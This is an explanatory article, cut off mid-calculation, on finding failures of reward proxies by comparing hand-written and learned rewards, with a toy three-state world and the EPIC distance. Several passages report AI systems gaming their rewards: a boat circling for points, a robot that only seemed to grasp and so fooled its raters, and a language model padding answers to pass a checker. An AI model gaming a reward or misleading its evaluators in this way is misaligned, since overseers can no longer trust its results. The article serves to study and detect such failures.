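# Comparing Learned and Hand-Written Rewards to Find Where a Proxy Fails

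## Two stand-ins for one goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. After every step the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total. Researchers have used the method to play video games, control simulated robots and shape the answers of large language models. In each case somebody has to decide where the reward comes from.

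A hand-written reward is a formula, program or set of rules that a person specifies. A learned reward is a model fitted to data, which predicts human judgements, such as preferences or ratings, or accounts for demonstrations. Both are proxies for the intended reward, which would score behaviour exactly as people want but is usually out of reach. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) treat them alike in this respect in *Correlated Proxies*. But a formula and a fitted model go wrong for different reasons, and often in different places, so people can use one to look for the failures of the other.

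### States, policies and regret

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. The environment is in some *state*, and the agent chooses an *action*. The environment then moves to a next state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The state, the action and the next state together make up a *transition*. Training changes the agent's *policy*, which is its rule for choosing actions.

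A world with three states, A, B and C, is enough to show much of what can go wrong. The agent can only go from A to B. From B it can stay or go to C, and from C it can only go back to A. The agent's designers want it to reach C repeatedly, so the intended reward is 3 for entering C and 0 for everything else.

To compare policies, we add up their rewards over time, by convention giving later rewards less weight. A reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. The sum is the discounted *return*, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, and the value of a policy is its expected return. In the three-state world $\gamma$ is 0.5, so a reward one step away counts for half and a reward three steps away for an eighth.

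The agent's only real choice is at B. If it always moves on, it collects 3 for entering C and nothing for going from C to A or from A to B, and it is back at B after three steps. The value of moving on therefore satisfies $V = 3 + 0.125V$, so $V = 3/0.875$, or about 3.43. If it stays at B forever, it collects 0. *Regret* is the amount of intended reward that a policy loses compared with a better one, so an agent that starts at B and never leaves has a regret of about 3.43.

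### Why people write rewards, and why they learn them

A hand-written reward formula needs no human data, takes little compute and is easy to inspect. It is the obvious choice where the goal is easy to state, as in a game with a score. Elsewhere, designers look for a measurable quantity that correlates with what they want. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars help to smooth the flow among human drivers. Average speed is a sensible reward there, because in ordinary driving higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, point out that an agent maximising average speed may have the cars block the on-ramps. In practice, the designer then edits the formula, retrains the agent and checks its behaviour again, which is slow and takes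 expertise that many specialists in traffic or medicine do not have.

Learned rewards are for tasks where people know good behaviour when they see it but cannot put it into a formula. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. They then fitted a neural network to the answers. If the network's predicted rewards add up to $R_1$ over one clip and $R_2$ over the other, the model takes the probability that a person prefers clip 1 to be

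$$\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

and fitting means adjusting the network until these probabilities match the recorded choices as well as possible. A lead of 1 in total reward corresponds to a preference about 73 percent of the time. The agent trains on the predicted reward while the comparisons keep coming in.

The same group built both kinds of reward for one task, a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the learned reward took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time, while the hand-written formula took two hours. The formula multiplies the speed of backward rotation by a factor that grows with height and a few other quantities. It works, though the group considered the resulting flip "a lot less elegant". Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues consider the cost of large preference data sets the main drawback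 of learning a reward from scratch. A learned reward can also be no better than the judgements behind it. OpenAI reports that a robot meant to grasp objects instead held its gripper between the object and the camera, so it only seemed to the evaluators to be grasping.

Language-model training also uses both kinds of reward. A hand-written, rule-based checker runs tests on a program or compares a final answer with the known solution. A learned grader is trained to score answers as people would. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe both as lossy compressions of what people want. A checker that checks only the final answer gives a lucky guess the same score as a sound derivation. A grader reduces many values to one number, and features such as an authoritative tone can largely determine the score.

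### Reward hacking and over-optimisation

Suppose the designer of the three-state world reasons that B is on the way to C, and writes a reward that also gives 3 for entering B.

| Transition | Intended reward | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 3 |
| B to B | 0 | 3 |
| B to C | 3 | 3 |
| C to A | 0 | 0 |

Staying at B now brings 3 at every step, worth $3/(1-0.5) = 6$. Repeating the circuit brings 3 at C, 0 at A and 3 on returning to B, so its value satisfies $V = 3 + 0.25 \times 3 + 0.125V$, which gives $V \approx 4.29$. Going round once and then staying at B is worth only 4.5. The agent therefore loops at B and never reaches C. Staying is better at any discount factor above zero, not just this low one, because it brings 3 every time while the circuit repeats 3, 0, 3.

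This is reward hacking, in which a policy does well on the proxy and badly on the intended reward. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a case in a full video game, the boat race CoastRunners, where players score by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, yet the agent scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

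Definitions of reward hacking differ in ways that matter for a comparison. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines it as occurring wherever the proxy reward for some state and action is far higher than the intended reward. By that definition, both A to B and B to B count as hacking. But all of the damage comes from the excess reward for staying at B. If the designer had set too high a reward only for the move from A to B, the agent would still have gone through C, since that is the only way back to A.

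Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, look at whole policies instead. They call two rewards hackable if there are two policies that the rewards rank in strictly opposite order, as happens here with staying and moving on. The definition is symmetric and doesn't specify which reward is the intended one, so it applies equally to a pair of proxies. It is also very easy to meet. If the agent may randomise freely, any two rewards that rank policies differently are hackable, unless one of them gives every policy the same value. As *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) remarks, the definition doesn't measure how much harm follows. Measuring that requires a quantity such as regret.

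Laidlaw and colleagues add a base policy as a baseline. Under their definition, a proxy must correlate with the intended reward on the base policy's behaviour, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy that earns less of the intended reward than the base policy. If the base policy is to move on from B, and all three starting states are equally likely, the agent makes three transitions equally often. The hand-written reward gives 3, 3 and 0 for them, the intended reward gives 0, 3 and 0, and the correlation is 0.5. The hand-written reward therefore looks like a fair proxy on the base policy's behaviour, but it fails because of a single reward, which it gives for a transition the base policy never makes.

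Over-optimisation is the same problem as it develops during training. The intended reward rises with the proxy for a while, then levels off or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by using a large reward model as the intended reward and training smaller models on its choices to serve as proxies. They tracked how far the policy had moved from its starting point using $d$, the square root of the KL divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions). When the system picked the answer the proxy scored highest out of many samples, the large model's score closely followed $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. This curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and then falls.

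More data raises the limit on achievable gain, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that this limit grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of human comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed. When $\log M$ is the smaller term, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 41 percent.

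Hand-written checkers can fail in the same way. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to explain why an access rule had allowed or blocked a request by citing the features of the request that mattered. The rules were small enough for a program to work out the true reasons exactly. A cruder checker tested only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision. After 150 training steps, the model scored 0.940 on the cruder checker, while its true score had dropped from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations with unnecessary features, which the cruder checker did not penalize. One explanation from late in training cites eight features when three settle the decision.

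### Three rewards, two of them visible

Gao and colleagues and Arunkumar and colleagues could see the failure because they used a known function as the intended reward. Ordinary training has no such function, and examining the training reward more closely does not replace it. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove this for checkers that pass every correct answer and perhaps some wrong ones. Two worlds can have the same checker, with every answer it passes correct in one and some of them wrong in the other. Because the checker gives the same labels in both, training runs the same way and leaves the same records, so a monitor that reads only those records cannot tell the worlds apart. Information about correctness has to come from outside those records. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly recommends logging real task metrics separately from the training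 reward.

A second proxy is one source of outside information, though a fallible one. On a common scale, the hand-written score is $q + e_h$ and the learned score is $q + e_l$, where $q$ is the intended reward and each $e$ is an error. Subtracting the learned score from the hand-written one cancels $q$ and leaves $e_h - e_l$. If the difference is not zero, at least one score contains an error, but judging how likely each is to be at fault requires further evidence. If the difference is zero, the errors are equal but not necessarily absent. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove for any number of scorers that an error they all share does not affect their disagreement and cannot be recovered from their scores alone.

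The three-state world shows both outcomes. If people compare clips of the agent, and the learned reward fitted to their choices gives points only for entering C, an agent looping at B scores 6 on the formula and 0 on the learned reward. Someone who sees only these scores can tell that a proxy has failed but not which one, because staying at B might have been the goal and the raters might have missed it. If the raters instead treat arriving at B as progress, as the designer did, the learned reward also gives 3 for it. The two rewards then agree on every transition, and the agent loops with a regret of 3.43.

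*SeekJudge* (2026) reports such a comparison for agents that operate a computer. During training, a learned reward model and a rule-based test both judged every attempt, and the agent optimised the reward model's verdict. With CUAJudge as the reward model, its pass rate rose 25.0 percentage points more than the pass rate under the rules. With SeekJudge, the difference was 4.2 points. The rules are also a proxy, so some of the difference could come from good solutions that they failed to credit, but a gap of 25 points needs an explanation.

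How much weight agreement between proxies deserves depends on how they were made. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models that differed only in their random seeds. The models performed similarly on familiar data but diverged once a policy had been optimised against one of them. A comparison can catch that kind of disagreement, but not the failures that all the models shared, such as summaries that grew too short when the reward was for factual accuracy. Models developed separately can also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known link between them, gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors.

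This is the reason to compare a formula with a fitted model rather than compare two fitted models. Afrin and Shihab likewise put most trust in checks that use different mechanisms, such as an exact program and a separate learned judge. But the person who writes the formula often writes the raters' instructions too, so a mistaken idea of the task can enter both rewards.

### The order of the comparison

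The engineer starts with how formulas and fitted models usually fail, to learn which gaps to expect. Next, the engineer removes differences between the reward functions that don't change behaviour. Two reward functions can give different numbers on every transition and still have the same best policies, so a distance between the two in the three-state world means little until such differences are removed. Then the engineer chooses which transitions to compare them on. If the data come only from agents that always leave B, they contain no case of staying there, and so none of the rewards that matter most.

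After measuring the distance between the two rewards, the engineer has to estimate how much regret it could represent, trace it to particular transitions, and gather evidence about which reward is wrong there. The engineer keeps comparing the rewards while the agent trains, because training takes the policy into states that the earlier data did not cover. The engineer can then repair the formula, collect new judgements or stop the run. The steps are the same for language models, where the two rewards are a rule-based checker and a learned grader.

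## How each kind of reward goes wrong

A hand-written reward usually goes wrong in ways its designer could work out on paper, because every term is visible. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) analysed other researchers' reward formulas this way. They collected 19 publications on training self-driving cars by reinforcement learning and studied ten in depth. Only one of the ten had fully described its reward and training set-up, so they wrote to the other nine research teams for the missing details.

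### Formulas that miss the task

Anything left out of a hand-written formula has no effect on the reward. Good driving means making progress, avoiding collisions and obeying traffic law, while also considering fuel use, wear on the car, passenger comfort and the effects on everyone outside. If the designer rewards progress and forgets comfort, the agent gets no penalty for braking violently.

A formula can also contain the right terms with the wrong weights. Knox and colleagues tested for this by comparing a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car. The researchers could calculate both totals for nine of the ten formulas, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher score.

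They then asked how much risk each formula would accept. If $G$ is the total reward for a drive, and a fraction $p$ of trips succeed while the rest end in a crash, driving is worth exactly as much as staying parked when

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

Suppose a parked car scores 0, a successful trip 10 and a crash −90. Then $p$ is 0.9, so the formula favors driving a car that crashes on one trip in twenty over leaving it parked. Even the strictest of the nine formulas would have approved a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States. One of the nine came from a racing game, where road safety is not the standard. Designers have a reason to keep the penalty low, since an agent that drives badly and is penalized heavily for crashes may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a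 low penalty and raising it to its proper weight as the driving improves.

Bonuses that an agent can collect repeatedly, like the 3 for entering B in the three-state world, usually start as hints. Success may come only at the end of a long drive, so designers add rewards for behaviour that tends to lead to it. This is called reward shaping, and Knox and colleagues found it in 13 of the 19 publications. Some formulas rewarded staying near the centre of the lane, and one penalised changing lanes, which also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Potential shaping gives hints without changing the best policies. But eight of the ten publications studied in depth used shaping, and none of the eight discussed this or any similar guarantee.

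The review found no cars driving in circles to collect rewards, perhaps because the designers had already noticed such behaviour and changed the rewards to prevent it. All eight research groups that described their design process had worked by trial and error. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports that 92 percent of 24 surveyed reinforcement-learning practitioners also designed rewards this way, and then examines the effects.

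The test world, Hungry Thirsty, is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's task is to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. A reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not hungry and thirsty or not thirsty. Thirty people with training in reinforcement learning had an hour each to write one, and 53 percent submitted a reward whose best policy fails the task in some layouts.

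One participant set the reward to 1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 when it was only hungry, −0.35 when it was only thirsty and −1 when it was both. The best policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever, which gives 0.3 on almost every step. An agent that leaves to eat will eventually get thirsty, and it loses 1 for every step back to the water on which it is also hungry. Most participants (83 percent) chose their numbers this way, by ranking how good each state seemed. Only 30 percent mentioned that the agent adds up rewards over time.

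Trial and error can also fit a reward formula to one learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 different rewards for this world and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did at the real task. When they changed only the discount factor or the learning rate, the new rankings barely correlated with the old ones, with rank correlations between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means identical rankings. In a smaller test with 107 rewards and four algorithms, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had passed over a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms.

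These results come from one tiny environment, so the percentages may not carry over to larger tasks. Still, a hand-tuned reward formula probably contains terms meant to help a particular algorithm learn, and a learned reward can disagree with those terms without either reward being wrong about the goal.

### How a reward comes out of human data

A fitted network has no written terms to inspect, so the engineer has to know what the fitting procedure assumes. The previous section's formula for preferences between two clips is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Its prediction depends only on the difference between the two clips' total rewards. In one clip from the three-state world, the agent goes from A to B to C, for an intended reward of 3. In another, it goes from A to B and stays there, for a reward of 0. The model predicts that people choose the first clip about 95 percent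 of the time.

Fitting estimates how much better one clip is than another from how often raters choose each. If they pick the first clip 80 times out of 100, the best-fitting difference in reward is $\ln(80/20)$, or about 1.39. If they pick it every time, no finite difference is large enough, and the fitted difference grows until training stops or something else limits it. Everybody prefers a parked car to a crash, and everybody may also prefer a smooth ride to a jerky one, so those two sets of answers alone don't show that the crash matters more.

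Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations by looking for one that would explain what a person did. This requires a behavioural model, an assumption about how a person's goals turn into actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe three common ones. In the simplest, the person always acts optimally. In maximum causal entropy, the person seeks reward while keeping their actions as random as possible. In Boltzmann rationality, the person makes mistakes, but is less likely to make those that lose more reward. The probability of action $a$ in state $s$ is then proportional to $e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$, where $Q^*$ is the return from taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards, and a higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes.

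At B in the three-state world, moving on is worth 3.43 and staying for one more step is worth half that, 1.71. With $\beta = 1$, a Boltzmann-rational person moves on about 85 percent of the time. The program has to recover the rewards from that percentage.

### What the data can never determine

Learning from demonstrations often can't fully recover the intended rewards, even with unlimited data and the right behavioural model. Suppose a perfect demonstrator always moves on from B. This behaviour fits a reward of 3 for entering C and 0 for everything else, but it also fits a reward that adds 1 for every step spent staying at B. With 3 for entering C and nothing for going from A to B, moving on is still the best choice for any reward below about 1.71 for staying at B. The demonstrations therefore rule out the designer's mistaken formula, under which staying is best, but can't distinguish a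 reward of 1 for staying from the correct 0.

This is called partial identifiability. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) analyzes how much ambiguity about the reward remains with different kinds of data.

| Unlimited data of this kind | What remains unknown |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Anything that leaves the same actions optimal |
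| A Boltzmann-rational person's choices in every state | Potential shaping, and how reward divides among the possible outcomes of an action |
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | A restricted form of potential shaping, and rewards for transitions that never come up |
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Only the rewards for impossible transitions |
| Error-free comparisons of clips of any length | The scale and the rewards for impossible transitions, and in some environments nearly everything except the order of the rewards |

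Error-free comparisons give less information about rewards than noisy ones, because in the Bradley–Terry model the rate of mistakes indicates how large the difference in reward is between two options.

The result for noisy clips also depends on comparing clips of different lengths, but many studies show people clips of equal length. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, prove that if clips are equal in length but episodes can vary, preferences based on summed reward may fail to identify a reward with the correct optimal policies. Suppose every step gives a reward of -1 until the agent reaches a goal. Adding 2 to the reward for every step raises the totals of two equal-length clips by the same amount, so it changes no comparison. But each step now gives a reward of 1, so the best policy is never to reach the goal.

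Much of this ambiguity is harmless if the engineer only wants the best policy for the environment that the data came from. According to Skalse and colleagues, most sources of data are good enough for that, although error-free comparisons are an exception when outcomes involve chance. The ambiguity can cause errors when the environment changes. Suppose an action has two equally likely outcomes, each worth 1. A reward of 11 for one and −9 for the other has the same average, so a demonstrator behaves identically under both rewards. If the first outcome becomes 90 percent likely, the average under the second reward rises to 9, while the true average is still 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the transition probabilities change, a reward inferred from demonstrations can give an action any average value. This can affect comparisons of rewards in a simulator if the demonstrations came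 from a real robot.

### Wrong assumptions about people

So far the behavioural model has been correct. In practice it never quite is, and the inferred reward absorbs the error.

One assumption is about which options a person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who overlooks a cheaper packet with more peanuts in it and buys an expensive one in flashy packaging. A program that assumes the shopper saw both packets infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

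To measure the damage, they simulated demonstrators in small grids containing lava, with 24 cases for each of five kinds of mismatch between the options the demonstrator had and the options the program assumed. The median regret, compared with a program that knew the real options, was zero for every kind. But some cases were far worse, particularly where the best option the program assumed was one the person didn't have, and the person also had options that the program didn't know about. In the extreme case, the person's best available choice is the worst on the program's list, so the program infers the opposite of what the person wants.

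Another assumption is that people judge a clip by the rewards in it. Knox and colleagues argue that people judge by regret instead. Where outcomes involve no chance, the regret of a clip is

$$V^*(\text{start}) - \left(R + V^*(\text{end})\right)$$

where $R$ is the total reward in the clip and $V^*$ is the best return available from a state. Return to the task in which each step costs 1. A clip of two steps towards the goal and a clip of two steps away from it both total −2, so the Bradley–Terry model applied to summed rewards predicts an even split. But the agent that walked away has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. Its regret is 4, against 0 for the other, and putting regret into the same formula predicts that 98 percent of people prefer the clip of the agent approaching the goal.

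Knox and colleagues collected people's preferences in a grid world and found that regret predicted them better than summed reward did. The regret model also led to better policies, but it assumes that raters recognise optimal behaviour, which is less plausible in tasks they don't know well.

If people judge by regret but the engineer fits summed rewards, the fitted numbers estimate the optimal advantage, not the reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes this mistake. In the walking task, the fitted reward would be 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away, while a correct hand-written formula gives −1 for both. The two rewards differ on every transition but have the same best policy, because in this task the difference happens to be potential shaping.

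In the worst case, a small error in the assumed model of human behavior can cause a large error in the learned reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves this for tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any set of demonstrations, there could be a demonstrator who is as close as you like to the assumed model, but whose true reward is so far from the inferred one that the squared error in the reward's parameters is more than half the largest possible. The proof relies on a contrived demonstrator who departs from the model only at the exact actions in the data.

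They also give a condition that rules such people out. Roughly, as the reward for something increases, an action that has started to become less likely must never become more likely again. (The technical name is strong log-concavity.) Under this condition, the expected squared error in the reward's parameters is at most

$$\frac{2}{c} \times D$$

where $D$ is the average KL divergence between the person's real and assumed behaviour, and $c$ measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving the error in the human model then halves the bound. In experiments with simulated biases, and with ten people playing a game called Lunar Lander, the inferred reward did improve as the human model improved. However, the unknown reward in these experiments came down to a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, which leaves little room for strange answers.

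Skalse and Abate are less hopeful. They object that two rewards can have similar parameters but favour very different behaviour, so they measure error with a behaviour-based distance that runs from 0 to 1. None of the three common behavioural models can guarantee an error below 0.5 if the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities are even slightly wrong. A wrong $\beta$ in the Boltzmann model does no harm, since the inferred reward still ranks policies correctly. These are worst-case results too, and they don't show how often a typical person's behaviour would cause such errors. But people's discount factors are hard to know, so an engineer should trust an inferred reward more when it has few unknown parameters and the demonstrator understood how the environment works.

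### Features that merely accompany good behaviour

A learned reward can go wrong even when the model of the human is right and the data are plentiful. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks. A known function served as the intended reward and labeled the comparisons. The reward models predicted new comparisons very well, but the policies trained with them mostly performed terribly.

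| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

A learned reward can fail through causal confusion, where the model rewards something that accompanied good behaviour in the data but didn't make it good. In the feeding task, a robot brings a spoon to a patient's mouth. Nearly all the recorded attempts approached from the front, so a smaller distance in front of the mouth correlated with better feeding. The model learned to reward a smaller signed distance, which becomes negative behind the mouth, instead of a smaller absolute distance. The learned reward was therefore higher for moving the spoon behind the patient's head than for feeding the patient. In the reaching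 task, faster joint movement correlated slightly with success in the data, and the trained robot folded its arm and spun.

In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the bad policy higher than the good one, so weak training of the policy was not the cause. Test accuracy did not reveal the problem either, since one reward model with 99.5 percent accuracy led to worse behaviour than another with 98.5 percent. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* calls this an error-regret mismatch and attributes it mainly to the policy moving away from the data during training.

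Tien and colleagues found several factors that make causal confusion worse. Irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, gave the model more coincidental correlations to learn, and random errors in the preferences hurt the policies even when accuracy stayed high. Missing inputs did the most damage in the feeding task. When the reward model couldn't observe the food, success fell from 97 percent to 4 percent, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy that also couldn't observe the food, but was trained on the intended reward, succeeded 99 percent of the time.

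### When a learned reward can check a formula

A learned reward is a useful check on a hand-written one only where it had data, and only for mistakes the two don't share. Suppose an engineer writes a feeding reward that uses the absolute distance from spoon to mouth. It will differ sharply from Tien and colleagues' learned reward behind the patient's head, but this is poor evidence against the formula because the learned reward had almost no data there. For the driving formulas, by contrast, if raters had compared many crashes with many parked cars, a reward fitted to their answers would very probably rank the parked car higher, and an engineer would have good reason to trust it over the formula.

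A comparison can't reveal mistakes that the formula and the reward model share. These sometimes come from the equipment. If the robot's sensors don't record the food, a formula and a reward model that both rely on those sensors may each give full reward for an empty spoon. People can also make the same mistake whether they are writing a formula or rating behaviour. Booth and colleagues cite earlier research in which non-experts who trained agents by giving feedback also judged each moment separately and largely ignored how rewards add up. Raters who score the hungry, thirsty agent may well give it credit for standing at the water, just as the expert did. A designer who edits a formula by trial and error until the behaviour looks right is relying on the same impression as a rater watching clips, so OpenAI's grasping robot could have fooled them both.

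## Removing differences that do not change behaviour

The obvious comparison, subtracting one reward from the other on every transition, misleads the engineer in the three-state world. The table gives three rewards for each of the nine transitions, including those the agent can't make. The hand-written reward is the designer's formula, which gives 3 for entering B or C.

| Leaving | Intended reward for entering A, B, C | Hand-written | Learned |
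|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 3 | 0, 3, 3 | 0, 1, 5 |
| B | 0, 0, 3 | 0, 3, 3 | −2, −1, 3 |
| C | 0, 0, 3 | 0, 3, 3 | −4, −3, 1 |

The hand-written reward makes the agent loop at B, even though its average gap from the intended reward is 1, compared with 1.67 for the learned reward. The learned reward makes the agent behave exactly as its designers want. Under the learned reward, staying at B brings −1 at every step, for a total of −2, while moving on brings 3, −4 and 1 in turn, and repeating that circuit is worth about 1.43.

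Subtracting the learned reward from the hand-written one also misleads an engineer who has only the two proxies. The difference is 4 both for staying at B, where the formula is wrong, and for going from C to A, where neither reward has a fault.

A change of scale causes a similar problem. Doubling the intended reward doesn't change which policy is best, but the doubled reward differs from the original by 1 on average, as much as the faulty formula does. Learned rewards often have an arbitrary scale because error-free comparisons of clips can't determine one.

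### Potential shaping

The learned reward in the table is the intended reward plus potential shaping. To shape a reward, we first give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential. Every transition from $s$ to $s'$ then brings an extra reward of

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here the potentials of A, B and C are 0, 2 and 4, and $\gamma$ is 0.5 as before. Going from A to B therefore adds $0.5 \times 2 - 0 = 1$ to the reward, and going from C to A adds $0.5 \times 0 - 4 = -4$.

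Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding a potential-based shaping term to a reward never changes which policies are best, whatever the potentials. They also proved that any other change to the reward, except rescaling it by a positive number, can lead to worse policies unless we assume more about the environment.

The first half of the result follows from adding up the extra rewards along a path through states $s_0, s_1, s_2$ and so on:

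$$\left[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\right] + \gamma\left[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\right] + \gamma^2\left[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\right] + \dots$$

The potential of each state after the first is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so the two cancel. After $T$ steps only $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$ remains. The first term shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows, so every policy that starts in $s_0$ loses the same amount, $\Phi(s_0)$. Starting at B, the value of moving on drops from 3.43 to 1.43 and the value of staying drops from 0 to −2, so the difference between them is still 3.43. Klassen (2016) notes in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that this holds for every policy, so near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal.

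Klassen's slides also show what happens with a bonus that isn't potential shaping. A bicycle loses 1 for every step and gets 100 at the goal, with no discounting. The designer adds 3 for each step towards the goal. A step forward now gains 2 and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle can gain 1 by going forward and back, and can repeat this forever. With potentials that rise by 3 per step towards the goal, the designer also subtracts 3 for each step back, so the round trip loses 2, as it did without the bonus. Klassen cites a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding towards a goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

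For tasks that end, Skalse and colleagues also require the potential to be 0 in every state where an episode ends. Otherwise, when an episode stops at $s_T$, the leftover $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ has not shrunk to 0 and acts as a bonus for stopping there. For example, a high potential on a crashed car would reward the agent for crashing.

Shaping matters for this comparison because both proxies can contain it. A designer may add potentials to the hand-written reward as hints, and demonstrations may not determine the potentials in the learned reward. Confusing regret with summed reward in the walking task also adds shaping, and the potential is each state's value under the best policy.

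Potentials do affect learning. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping a learner's reward with potentials produces the same updates as adding those potentials to its initial value estimates. Two agents trained briefly on equivalent rewards may therefore behave differently, so a difference in behaviour alone isn't evidence that the rewards encode different goals.

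### EPIC

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) uses this theorem to define a distance between rewards, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). Two rewards are equivalent in this paper if positive rescaling and potential shaping can turn one into the other. EPIC is 0 for any equivalent pair and never more than 1. Computing it takes two steps and doesn't require training a policy.

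The first step is canonicalisation, which rewrites each reward in a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma L(s') - L(s) - \gamma\bar{L}$$

Here $L(s)$ is the average reward for leaving state $s$ when we draw the action and the next state at random from distributions that the engineer chooses. $\bar{L}$ is the average of $L$ over all states, weighted by the same distribution as the next states. To see why shaping disappears, we can put the shaping reward $F$ through the formula by itself. If $m$ is the average potential, the four terms give:

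| Term | Purpose | Contribution from shaping |
|---|---|---|
| $R(s,a,s')$ | Starts from the original reward | $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ |
| $+\gamma L(s')$ | Adds the discounted average reward for leaving $s'$ | $\gamma^2 m - \gamma\Phi(s')$ |
| $-L(s)$ | Subtracts the average reward for leaving $s$ | $\Phi(s) - \gamma m$ |
| $-\gamma\bar{L}$ | Removes any constant added to every reward | $\gamma m - \gamma^2 m$ |

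The last column adds up to zero, and the formula only adds and averages, so a shaped reward and the original have the same canonical form. The slides by Gleave and colleagues describe shaping as "moving reward in time". Canonicalisation moves the reward to a standard place, after which the average reward for leaving any state is zero.

The second step compares the canonical rewards over a coverage distribution, the collection of transitions that the engineer has chosen. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two sets of numbers, the Pearson distance is

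$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

It is 0 when the canonical rewards rise and fall together perfectly, about 0.71 when they are uncorrelated and 1 when they are exact opposites. Multiplying one reward by a positive constant doesn't change its correlation with the other, so this step removes differences of scale.

### The calculation for nine state pairs

In the three-state world, suppose all nine moves count equally, both in the averages and in the correlation. The learned reward for leaving A averages 2, for leaving B 0 and for leaving C −2, and the overall average is 0. The canonical reward for going from A to C is therefore

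$$5 + 0.5 \times (-2) - 2 - 0.5 \times 0 = 2$$

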